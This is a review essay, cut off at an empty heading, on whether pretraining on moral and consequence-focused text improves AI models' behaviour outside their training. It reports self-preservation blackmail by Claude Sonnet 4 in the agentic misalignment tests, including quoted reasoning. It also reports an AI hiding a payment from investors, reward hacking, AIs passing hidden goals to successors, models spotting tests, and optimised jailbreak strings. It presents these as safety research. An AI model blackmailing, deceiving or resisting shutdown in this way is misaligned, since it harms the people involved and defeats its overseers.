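# Does pretraining on reasoning about consequences improve out-of-distribution ethical behaviour?

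## What the question means and what would count as evidence

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. Developers train it in stages, and at each stage they can try to influence how the finished model behaves when a task raises a moral question. Most of that effort has gone into the last stage, where developers show the model good answers or reward it for giving them. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups changed the first stages by adding text that explains why acts are right or wrong. Some of them also removed harmful text. The question is whether a model trained on these explanations, especially ones that trace what an act leads to and whom it helps or harms, behaves better in situations unlike those in its training. The hardest cases are those in which the model can reach its goal only by doing wrong.

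### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in hundreds of billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. It can then continue text fluently, but it learns to act as an assistant only in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations that show the desired responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

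Many developers now insert midtraining, a shorter stage of training on selected documents, between pretraining and post-training. The word has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the other two, with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

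*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses "midtraining" to mean the last part of pretraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that someone else has already pretrained. Most experiments also start from an existing model, which avoids the expense of pretraining a new one. Much of the evidence about "pretraining" on moral text therefore comes from models that had already been trained on web text before they were given the moral text. The moral text usually consists of synthetic documents: articles, stories or textbook passages that another language model wrote for the purpose.

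### Where post-training falls short

Post-training works largely by example, and no developer can write one for every situation a model will meet. Baines and colleagues distinguish two ways it can fail. The examples may not cover the new situation, or they may fit several motives equally well, so that the model learns the wrong one.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into the problem of coverage with Claude 4. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of that model's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses to send email or run programs. When researchers placed the model in fictional workplaces as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed people. Kutasov and colleagues think that where a model has few relevant examples, it falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI, much of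 which comes from science fiction. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Tice and colleagues call this fallback the alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on, before post-training, when someone prompts it to play a given character.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of motives with a deliberately trivial case. An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie may favour cheap things, American things, or just cream cheese. The same problem arises when more is at stake. If an assistant declines to reveal a customer's records in every training conversation, it could be acting from concern for the customer, obedience to the employer, or a habit of refusing whenever the word "confidential" appears. If the employer then ordered it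 to reveal the records, an assistant motivated by obedience would comply, while one motivated by concern for the customer would refuse.

Moral text in earlier training might help with both problems. It can touch on far more kinds of situation than a set of conversations, and it can state the motive that the conversations leave open. Whether it helps in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what the text contains.

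### One act, written four ways

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) predates the present experiments and offers a useful model for text about consequences. Crowdworkers wrote 12,000 narratives of seven sentences each. The first three sentences give a norm, a situation and a character's intention. The story then splits into two branches, in which the character fulfils the intention either by following the norm or by breaking it. Each branch has one sentence for the action and one for its likely consequence.

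In one of the stories James has a lively border collie and wants to tire her out. The norm is that people keep their pets on a leash. A writer of training text could put the episode in any of four forms:

| Kind of text | The episode in that form |
|---|---|
| The act alone | James wants to tire out his border collie. He keeps her on the leash and walks her for an hour. |
| The act with a verdict | The same, and then: "James did the right thing." |
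| The act with a principle | The same, and then: "People should keep their pets on a leash." |
| The act with its consequences | The same, and then: "She collapses on the floor when they get home. Off the leash she would have jumped up at a passer-by, who would have threatened to call animal control." |

An account of the act alone is a demonstration. A principle and a chain of consequences are both reasons for the act, and experimenters have seldom separated them. The story also shows why a chain of consequences needs to cover both what James did and what he could have done instead. Keeping the dog on the leash tired her, as he wanted, but letting her run loose would have tired her too. The reason for the norm appears only in the second case, where his convenience leaves a stranger worse off.

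Text that describes the consequences of actions can give away which actions are moral, as Emelin and colleagues found in their own data. They trained a classifier to tell moral actions from immoral ones. On norms unlike those in its training data, it was right 84% of the time when given only the action, 92% when also given the norm, and 99% when given the consequences too. With the consequences alone, accuracy was 98 to 99%. The crowdworkers had tended to write happy endings for good acts and unhappy endings for bad ones, so the classifier could use the tone of the ending to label the act. A training corpus with the same pattern could teach a model that good acts have pleasant consequences without teaching it how actions lead to their consequences.

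The texts in the recent experiments mix different kinds of content. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI that chooses well in a high-stakes situation and include why it avoided the alternative. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections into web pages. These reflections comment on the preceding passage and cite articles of a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Li and colleagues wrote documents about a similar statement, which explains, among much else, why a model with limited knowledge can be wrong to think that the end justifies the means. That explanation gives the model a reason to distrust its own forecasts of consequences.

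### Predicting, judging and acting

Pretraining on text about consequences could improve three abilities: predicting what an act will lead to, judging whether the act is right, and acting on that judgement. A model may get better at one of these without getting better at the next.

*Moral Stories* tests prediction directly. A classifier receives an action and a consequence, and classifies the consequence as belonging to that action or to its opposite in the same story. It was right 88% of the time with the action alone as context, and 95% with the norm, situation and intention added. Writing a consequence is harder than recognising one. When a model wrote consequences using the action and all the added context, human judges found 85% plausible for moral actions and 68% for immoral ones. These models date from 2020. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, simply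 assume that current models can list the options in a dilemma and predict their likely results.

Galatolo and colleagues test judgement. They ask whether a model could serve as a moral assistant, a system that helps a person think through a hard choice, and they divide the reasoning into two steps. The model first turns an abstract value into a precept for the case at hand. It then checks whether each action and its consequence satisfy or contradict the precept. In one case, a doctor considers helping a terminally ill patient to die. The model derives a precept to uphold life from the value of sanctity and concludes that helping the patient die would violate it.

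In one half of the benchmark, models grade reasoning that others have written, and the researchers compare those grades with human annotators' grades. The best model matched the humans 42% of the time on the first step and 71% on the second. Part of that gap arises because the first step had five possible grades and the second only two. In the other half, models write the reasoning themselves and a trained classifier scores it. The best score on the second step was 98%, but this figure is less reliable than it looks because the classifier agreed with human labels only 75% of the time when the researchers checked it.

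None of this measures conduct. Galatolo and colleagues observe that valid moral advice does not require an ethical agent behind it. Kutasov and colleagues print the reasoning of a model that blackmails an employee to avoid a shutdown. The model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail", calls the matter a grey area, and goes ahead because a shutdown would end its service to its assigned goal. It at least partly judges the act and still carries it out. It also traces consequences, but only those that bear on its goal, and leaves out the employee's ruined marriage. More practice at tracing consequences would not help such a model unless the practice also changed whose interests it considers.

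*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) stresses the same distinction, because a model that overlooks a harm needs a different remedy from one that sees it and proceeds. In one simulation, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself by removing it from the accounts at his request. In another run of that simulation, it recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. The model could therefore spot the problem, but did not reliably do so or act on it. Lynch and colleagues treat its written reasoning with caution, since that reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

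### Tests far from the training text

A test is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training in some way that matters, such as the topic, the format, the model's role, or what the right choice requires giving up. Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 questions for which they wrote no documents, so the topics were new, but the format was still a choice between two options. Minder and colleagues also used two-option dilemmas, with scenarios that their training never targeted. Results can depend on how far the test is from the training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports clear differences between its models on questions close to the added documents, but no significant difference on average when the models acted as agents.

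The agentic misalignment tests, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues introduced in 2025, add a goal conflict. The model can reach its assigned goal, or preserve itself, only by acting wrongly. Many later experiments use these tests or variants of them.

1. The researchers write instructions that make the model the email agent of a fictional company and give it a goal, such as serving American interests.
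2. The model reads the company's email and finds that executives plan to shut it down or replace it.
3. The same email contains a harmful way out. In the blackmail scenario, Kyle, the employee who is about to wipe the system, is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to use this.
4. The model writes out its reasoning and then acts. It may threaten Kyle, raise a legitimate objection, or carry on with its work.
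5. A scorer, often another language model, reads the result and decides whether it counts as misconduct. The share of runs with misconduct is the misalignment rate.

According to the LessWrong post *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, the original study found that either of two triggers was sufficient: a threat to replace or restrict the model, or a clash between its goal and the company's new direction. Other scenarios gave the model a chance to commit corporate espionage or let someone die. Li and colleagues give three reasons why such a test is very different from training in good conduct that consists of short conversations. The test involves long work with tools, the model must discover the opportunity for itself, and turning it down means accepting its own replacement.

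Rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because the papers test different behaviours and score them differently. Kutasov and colleagues average over blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, while Li and colleagues include leaks of company data and danger to an employee. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts blackmail only if the model contacts the victim and implies that it will reveal the secret unless the victim complies, so telling Kyle's boss about the affair to get Kyle dismissed does not count. Louis Thomson, who audited the test's built-in scorers, found that they miss blackmail unless the model mentions its leverage in an email to the victim. A low rate can therefore leave out conduct that most people would call blackmail, or something close to it.

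A model may also recognise the test. In Lynch and colleagues' 2026 simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. Newer models may have been pretrained on descriptions of the original scenarios. Most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments avoid this second problem because they used models that finished pretraining before the scenarios were published.

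### The comparison that would answer the question

Suppose a developer pretrains several copies of one model, varying only one slice of the text. The first copy is trained on thousands of episodes that give only the acts and verdicts. The second gets the same episodes with principles, and the third gets them with traced consequences. All three get the same number of tokens, because otherwise any gain might come from more text about ethics in general. A fourth copy gets none of this text, and the developer filters harmful documents out of its data. Filtering is the obvious alternative to adding text, although Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs did more. A fifth copy gets the text about consequences only in post-training, which shows whether early exposure matters. A sixth, with none of these changes, serves as the baseline.

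All six copies then go through the same post-training, except that the fifth also gets its extra text. The developer tests them on goal conflicts very different from the episodes, both before and after reinforcement learning, and repeats the experiment with different random starting points. If the third copy did better than both the second and the fifth on those tests, the developer could attribute the improvement to the early text about consequences.

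No published study appears to make the whole comparison. The main ones each supply a part:

| Study | Same amount of text with and without reasons | Filtered model | Same text only in post-training | Most distant test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Two-option questions on new topics |
| Minder and colleagues | Partly: summaries in place of reflections, in small models | Yes | Partly: the baselines meet similar reflections there | Two-option moral dilemmas |
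| Li and colleagues | Yes: rules with reasons against rules with more detail | No | Partly: conversations that follow the same rules | Agentic misalignment |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Only in example conversations | No | Partly: documents recast as chat | Agentic misalignment |
| Baines and colleagues | No: worked examples against descriptions | No | No | Rules of an invented trading world that fine-tuning left out |

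Minder and colleagues come closest on timing. They trained models on the same reflections either throughout pretraining or only at its end, then gave them identical post-training. Li and colleagues come closest on content, though their reasons mix values, motives and consequences, and they introduce their text in midtraining. None of the five studies isolates consequences. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* combines documents with later chat examples, and *MoralReason* (2025) teaches moral reasoning only after pretraining, so neither shows what pretraining on reasoning about consequences does by itself.

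The computing power needed for training explains much of this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) acknowledges that its comparison between documents and example conversations is not clean, because full training takes too much computing power. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Training six copies would take about 120,000 hours, even without repeating any runs.

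## Removing harmful text or rewriting it with explanations

Developers already filter some harmful documents out of the training data, usually by blocking certain websites and swear words. A stricter filter leaves a model with less bad conduct to imitate, but also with fewer chances to learn what harm looks like, and it doesn't teach the model why the conduct is harmful. Several research groups have therefore kept the harmful material but labelled it or rewritten it as a lesson.

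### Labelling sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They wanted a model to see undesirable text during pretraining without learning to produce it. In their best method, conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence of the training data, for example for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language that might drive people out of a discussion). They put a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence based on its score, and the model learns to predict the labels and sentences together. To generate text, they prompt the model with the "good" label.

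The models had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and saw 3.32 billion tokens, both tiny by current standards. The average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. Filtering also did well, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on the two other tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy Python code. Using labels from the start also helped. On the personal information task, the model with labels throughout training scored 0.0013 (lower is better), against 0.0018 for one that got labels only in the second half.

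A label of this kind marks a sentence as bad and gives no reason.

### Turning harmful pages into lessons

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added reasons to the training text and worked at a much larger scale. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, mostly from educational web pages, code and mathematics.

The researchers first used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate the harmfulness of a sample of pages from 0 to 5. A page scoring 0 suits any audience, a 3 may contain stereotypes or moderate violence, and a 5 contains material such as hate speech, threats or instructions for illegal acts. The researchers trained a small classifier on these ratings, ran it alongside a language model that followed the same rating instructions, and kept the higher of the two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless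 text. Automatic raters can be badly wrong. One model the researchers tried gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

What happened to a page then depended on its score:

1. Pages scoring 0 stayed as they were.
2. A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 as, for instance, a textbook chapter, a podcast for schoolchildren or a talk between parent and child. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The rewritten corpus came to over 100 billion tokens.
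3. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, says what is wrong with it and may suggest an alternative.
4. A language model then recast those dialogues as articles for an educational website. Maini and colleagues call this part "moral education".
5. In a further version, the researchers scattered a special warning token through harmful passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length.

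A decoding method called SafeBeam uses the warning token after training. It keeps several candidate continuations of a text and, at each step, drops the half after which the model is most likely to produce the warning token.

Most of the explanations in this corpus give reasons, but these tend to be principles rather than chains of consequences. One original page is the caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and the parent calls lynching a painful part of history, links it to racism and states the principle that everyone deserves kindness. The passage printed in the paper does not trace what the lynchings led to. The instructions for writing the moral education articles are also to focus on the ethical principle.

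### The effect of each ingredient

All the models went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, almost all attacks failed, regardless of the pretraining data. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and sent them harmful requests from four standard test sets. The attack success rate is the share of requests a model complied with.

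| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Warning tokens added | about 8% | about −12 |

Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but their own figures show that it brought the smallest. It lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than any other addition. The drop was also the smallest in proportion, at a fifth of the remaining successes compared with a quarter for the refusals. The rate was the lowest up to that point because moral education was added after the other two.

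The 5.1 points measure the effect of adding moral education to a model already trained on explanations in the rewritten pages and the refusals, so they can't be read as the whole value of explaining why something is harmful. Moral education might have done more if it had come first. It might also have helped by supplying more text on harmful subjects. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the extra text, the researchers would have had to compare refusals that give a reason with bare refusals on the same requests, and none of the steps in the table does so.

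The measures did little harm to general ability. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% for the raw-text model and 42.9% for the model with rewriting, refusals and moral education, although the mathematics score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The timing of the warning tokens affected the attack success rate, which was about 30% when the researchers introduced the tokens only in fine-tuning.

### When to start

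Some of the same researchers then varied the timing. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The rewritten pages, refusals and moral education came in from the very start, after 20% of the tokens (120 billion), after 60% (360 billion) or never. Until they came in, a model saw only safe pages. One set of models also received the warning tokens. The best starting point depended on how the researchers drew text from the finished model:

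| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack strings in the last row come from an automated search for characters that get the model to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

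In their summary, Sam and colleagues recommend starting early. The SafeBeam results fit this advice in three of the four tests, but with ordinary sampling the models did best after a first period on safe text alone. They hypothesize that a model may need general competence before it can learn lessons about harm, whereas long repetition strengthens the link between the warning token and harmful text. An earlier start also means more tokens of safety text, so timing and quantity vary together, but the researchers point out that more such text did not consistently produce a safer model.

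The most consistent benefit of starting early was in the models' internal activations. A simple classifier trained on these activations was best at telling safe pages from harmful ones when the measures, above all the warning tokens, had been present from the beginning. The researchers always introduced the moral education articles together with the other measures, so the study does not show when explanations in particular help most. Finer experiments would take a lot of compute, since each pretraining run occupied 32 H100 chips for six to seven days.

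### Why removing bad text can backfire

In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw web text. Their explanation is that a model trained without unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already found that filtering out toxic pages made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it.

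Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept, max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*, where each *v* is a direction of length one. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve concepts, a concept was highly entangled when it was rare in the training data and became less so as its share of the data grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on clean text will represent it in a direction that overlaps heavily with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage them too.

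To test this on language, they pretrained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, which totalled 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which pushes a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

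| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was worse than the clean model before treatment but better after every treatment, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering damaged its general text prediction more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare weak steering of the 4chan model with medium steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model scored 16.3 against the clean model's 28.3 (lower is better) and also predicted ordinary text better. With steering, a 4chan share of 10% worked best, and larger shares reduced the gain.

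This result complicates the case for explanations, because the forum posts gave the model a clearer concept of toxicity without explaining why they were hurtful. Some of the benefit that Maini and colleagues found could therefore come from exposure to harmful subjects, whatever the text said about them. Exposure cannot account for all of it, because their raw-text model was trained on the same subjects and still did worse than the model trained on rewritten pages.

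Both experiments concern toxic or dangerous text in general. Filtering out only stories about misbehaving AIs, or only the documents that data attribution links to a behaviour, would remove much less text and could have different effects.

Even a model trained on perfectly filtered text can combine harmless knowledge into harmful behaviour. To address this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, insert short safety reflections between the sentences of ordinary pretraining text, so that the model practises judging whether the preceding text is safe. This made attacks on 1.7-billion-parameter models, including fine-tuning attacks, less successful. In a synthetic medical world they built for controlled comparisons, reflections prevented unsafe behaviour better than either filtering or rewriting. The added text comments on a passage, as in Minder and colleagues' work, but it is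 about safety rather than the articles of a constitution.

### Text that describes a wrong in order to condemn it

Explaining why an act is wrong usually means describing the act, and a model may learn the description without the condemnation. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) reports that models can fail to learn the negations in their training documents. If this also happens with moral text, a story about an embezzler that ends "and this was wrong" could teach a model to embezzle.

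*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on code with security holes and then asked it for ordinary programs. Without fine-tuning, 16.7% of its programs had such holes. After training on the bad code presented as correct, 83.3% did. When the same kind of code came wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE", the share was still 76.7%, and every one of those outputs reproduced the warning. The model had learned that a warning comes before bad code, and it wrote both. After training on prose that explained the danger without showing any code, 33.3% of its programs had security holes.

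The 33% rate is worrying for moral education because it is twice the 17% baseline, but the sample is probably too small to separate the two with confidence. All the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about thirty outputs per condition. The gap between code with warnings and prose without code is much larger and easier to trust. The study covers only fine-tuning and code, so it shows a risk for pretraining on moral text but doesn't measure it.

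Disclaimers can also fail to prevent false beliefs in a much larger model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that asserted false facts. In one variant, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in absurd claims, such as a different law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. When shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it was not. During training, it either did not use that ability or absorbed the claim anyway. By analogy, a model trained on an article that gives a plausible excuse for a wrong act ("nobody checks these accounts, so nobody is hurt") and then rejects it could still come to believe the excuse.

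Maini and colleagues' models became safer after training on text full of harmful subjects, and one likely reason is the order of events in that text. A language model learns what tends to come next. In the refusal dialogues, a refusal follows the harmful request, so imitation produces the right behaviour, whereas in Enkhbayar's files bad code follows the warning. The rewriting instructions offer some further protection because they require each sentence to be safe by itself, rather than leaving the correction to the end. With labels and warning tokens, the developer deliberately uses imitation by letting the model associate a mark with bad text, then steering it away from that mark at generation.

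A writer of moral training text could apply the same principle by ending episodes with the right act and keeping the wrong one hypothetical. The document screen in *It's Just a Small Weapon* applies a similar rule to text about an AI's character. It rejects any document in which the AI breaks its constitution, even if the document calls this a failure, but allows hypothetical violations and statements of what the AI should avoid. This rule limits text about consequences because it excludes any story in which the AI does wrong and the reader sees who suffers for it.

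### Refusing a request and passing up an opportunity

Almost all these tests measure whether a model writes something toxic or complies with a harmful request. In Maini and colleagues' tests, the model loses nothing by refusing. In the agentic misalignment tests, nobody asks the model for blackmail, and it may fail to achieve its goal if it doesn't blackmail someone. Toxicity scores are even less relevant, because blackmail can be politely worded.

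The test sets are also similar to the training data. The refusal dialogues cover fraud, hacking, harassment and physical harm, and the test prompts are requests for help with much the same things, so the models are tested on new requests in a familiar kind of situation. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably need further work to make agents reliable where the right action depends on context.

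Training that changes a model's answers doesn't necessarily change its decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. Asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game whose choices depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true text. A model that has learned to say why blackmail is wrong could similarly fail to act on that reasoning, though this study tested facts rather than values.

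The finding most likely to carry over is that pretraining text can affect how well a model's safety lasts through further training, even when tests straight after post-training find no effect. Maini and colleagues' models all looked equally safe after post-training, but a little mathematics training revealed large differences between them that came from pretraining. The mathematics training was mild, however, because it neither rewarded harmful behaviour nor gave the models a goal that harmful behaviour would serve.

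## Documents about well-behaved AIs, and a retest in a reasoning model

Maini and colleagues changed how the training text handles harmful subjects of every kind. Tice and colleagues changed only how it portrays AI systems, then tested their models on choices where the wrong option would bring the AI more power or let it avoid a shutdown. These choices resemble goal conflicts more than requests for harmful information do, although the model picks an answer without acting on it. OpenAI later repeated the experiment in a reasoning model with much heavier post-training and got a weaker result.

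### Why descriptions of AIs might matter

When a freshly pretrained model is told that it is an AI assistant with a chance to escape a shutdown, its most likely continuation depends on what AIs in its training data do in that situation. Many of those AIs are science-fiction villains, and others appear in research papers about how an AI might deceive its developers. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained to predict such text may adopt the bad goals it describes. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is real, text about well-behaved AIs should likewise produce better-behaved models.

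The hypothesis is that frequent mentions of deception in training data make a model more likely to choose it. This is more about whether the model treats deception as typical of an AI than about whether it can represent what deception is. Some readers of Turner's post objected that a capable model would work out how to deceive even if developers removed every mention of deception. That is probably true, but it doesn't address how likely the model is to choose deception.

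The clearest early evidence came from Anthropic, where Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a Claude model on invented articles reporting that Claude constantly engages in reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score) and another on articles reporting that it never does. The first copy cheated more on a task that made cheating tempting. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project replies that this reveals little about ordinary pretraining, because Hu and colleagues added the articles by fine-tuning, which makes them stand out far more than they would in a web corpus, and because post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. The group considers pretraining a minor influence on conduct and expects post-training to matter more as developers spend more computing power on it. In Transformer's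 *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself calls the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

To settle the matter, researchers had to put the text into pretraining itself and see whether its effect survived post-training.

### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each with different text about AI systems:

| Version | Text about AI systems |
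|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Whatever the web text contained |
| Filtered | Most of it removed |
| Misaligned documents added | The web text, plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs choose badly |
| Aligned documents added | The web text, plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs choose well |

The filter was crude. It removed any page that contained one of about 220 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other pages. The keywords that triggered the filter most often were largely technical, such as "machine learning", so the filter also removed a good deal of neutral discussion. A difference between the filtered and unfiltered models therefore can't be attributed to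 stories about bad AIs alone.

To measure the results, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor adopt the developers' goals, or it can pass on its own goals and make evaluators think the successor is obedient. In every scenario, the misaligned option is tempting because it would help an AI achieve almost any goal of its own.

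Of these questions, 2,671 drew on blogs, essays, podcasts and AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The researchers generated synthetic documents for all 2,671. The rest drew on an AI safety textbook and had no matching documents.

Before post-training, the researchers use the questions to estimate each model's alignment prior for the character "AI", which is the chance that it picks the misaligned option. Each prompt ends with an open bracket, so the next token is an option's letter. The researchers ask every question in four wordings, with the options in both orders, and report the average share of misaligned choices. A model that guessed at random would score 50%.

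### What the documents contained

For each matched question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The collection contains nearly 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens. It includes research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, film synopses and passages of science fiction.

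For each document, the writing models were told to explain what the AI did, why, and why it would not take the other option. The instructions emphasised the AI's "preferences and propensities". The models were not asked to give consequences, but they often did. One document, written as a research paper, describes an AI that finds a hidden flaw while checking code for a data centre. Reporting the flaw will trigger an audit that could bring the AI under closer scrutiny. The AI reports it anyway, because an intruder could use the flaw to steal data and disrupt operations, and the AI judges that harm far greater than the inconvenience of an audit.

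One textbook-style document describes an AI that could leave itself a backdoor into a system for use after its permissions end. The AI decides not to because outsiders might find and misuse the backdoor. The document also lists as a reason that honest reporting helps the AI keep its influence under proper review, so concern for others appears alongside something close to self-interest. In the documents that Tice and colleagues print, the harms are mostly abstract, such as lost trust or reputational damage, and rarely fall on a particular person.

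The experiment does not isolate the effect of this reasoning. No version of the model was trained on documents that only record the AI's choice, and the misaligned documents justify their choices as fully as the aligned ones do. A difference between the models trained on these two sets must come from which choice the AI makes and what the reasons favour, so it can't show whether the reasons were needed.

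### A large effect on two-option questions

The table gives the share of misaligned choices. After post-training, the models answered under the instruction "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

| Version | Matched questions, before post-training | Unmatched questions, before | Matched questions, after | Unmatched questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
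| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, the aligned documents lowered the rate on matched questions by 36 points, while the filter lowered it by 14. The documents helped nearly as much on unmatched questions. Combining the two reduced the rate to 4% on both sets, but most of that extra benefit disappeared during post-training. This is convenient for developers, because adding documents is much easier than filtering a web corpus well.

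The baseline rate of 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce, and the unfiltered model was the most inclined to favour one letter whatever the options said. A model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%, because the researchers reversed the order of the options. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a better understanding of the questions, with no change in what the model favours. Better understanding can't explain all the results, however, because misaligned documents pushed the rate to 74% in a later variant, well above what guessing would produce.

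All versions had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then preference training. Afterwards, a gap of 25 points remained between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents. This is evidence against the view that post-training simply overrides earlier training. But the comparison favours the documents, because they covered the subjects of the test, such as deception and the pursuit of power, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the aligned-documents model did slightly worse after post-training, going from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in subjects, but they did not try post-training examples on the same subjects as the documents.

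Given the same instruction, OLMo 2 7B, an openly published model of about the same size, chose the misaligned option on 8% of the matched questions and 4% of the unmatched ones, without any of these documents added to its training. The comparison isn't controlled, because OLMo 2 7B is much more capable, averaging 64% on seven general benchmarks against 45% for the aligned-documents model. Still, developers can evidently get rates below 10% on this test with ordinary training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time.

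The oddest result in the table is that the model trained on misaligned documents was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards did clearly better than the unfiltered model on both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct makes it easier for later training to suppress that conduct, which is also how Li, Chen and colleagues explained their 4chan result.

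### Late documents and the cost to ability

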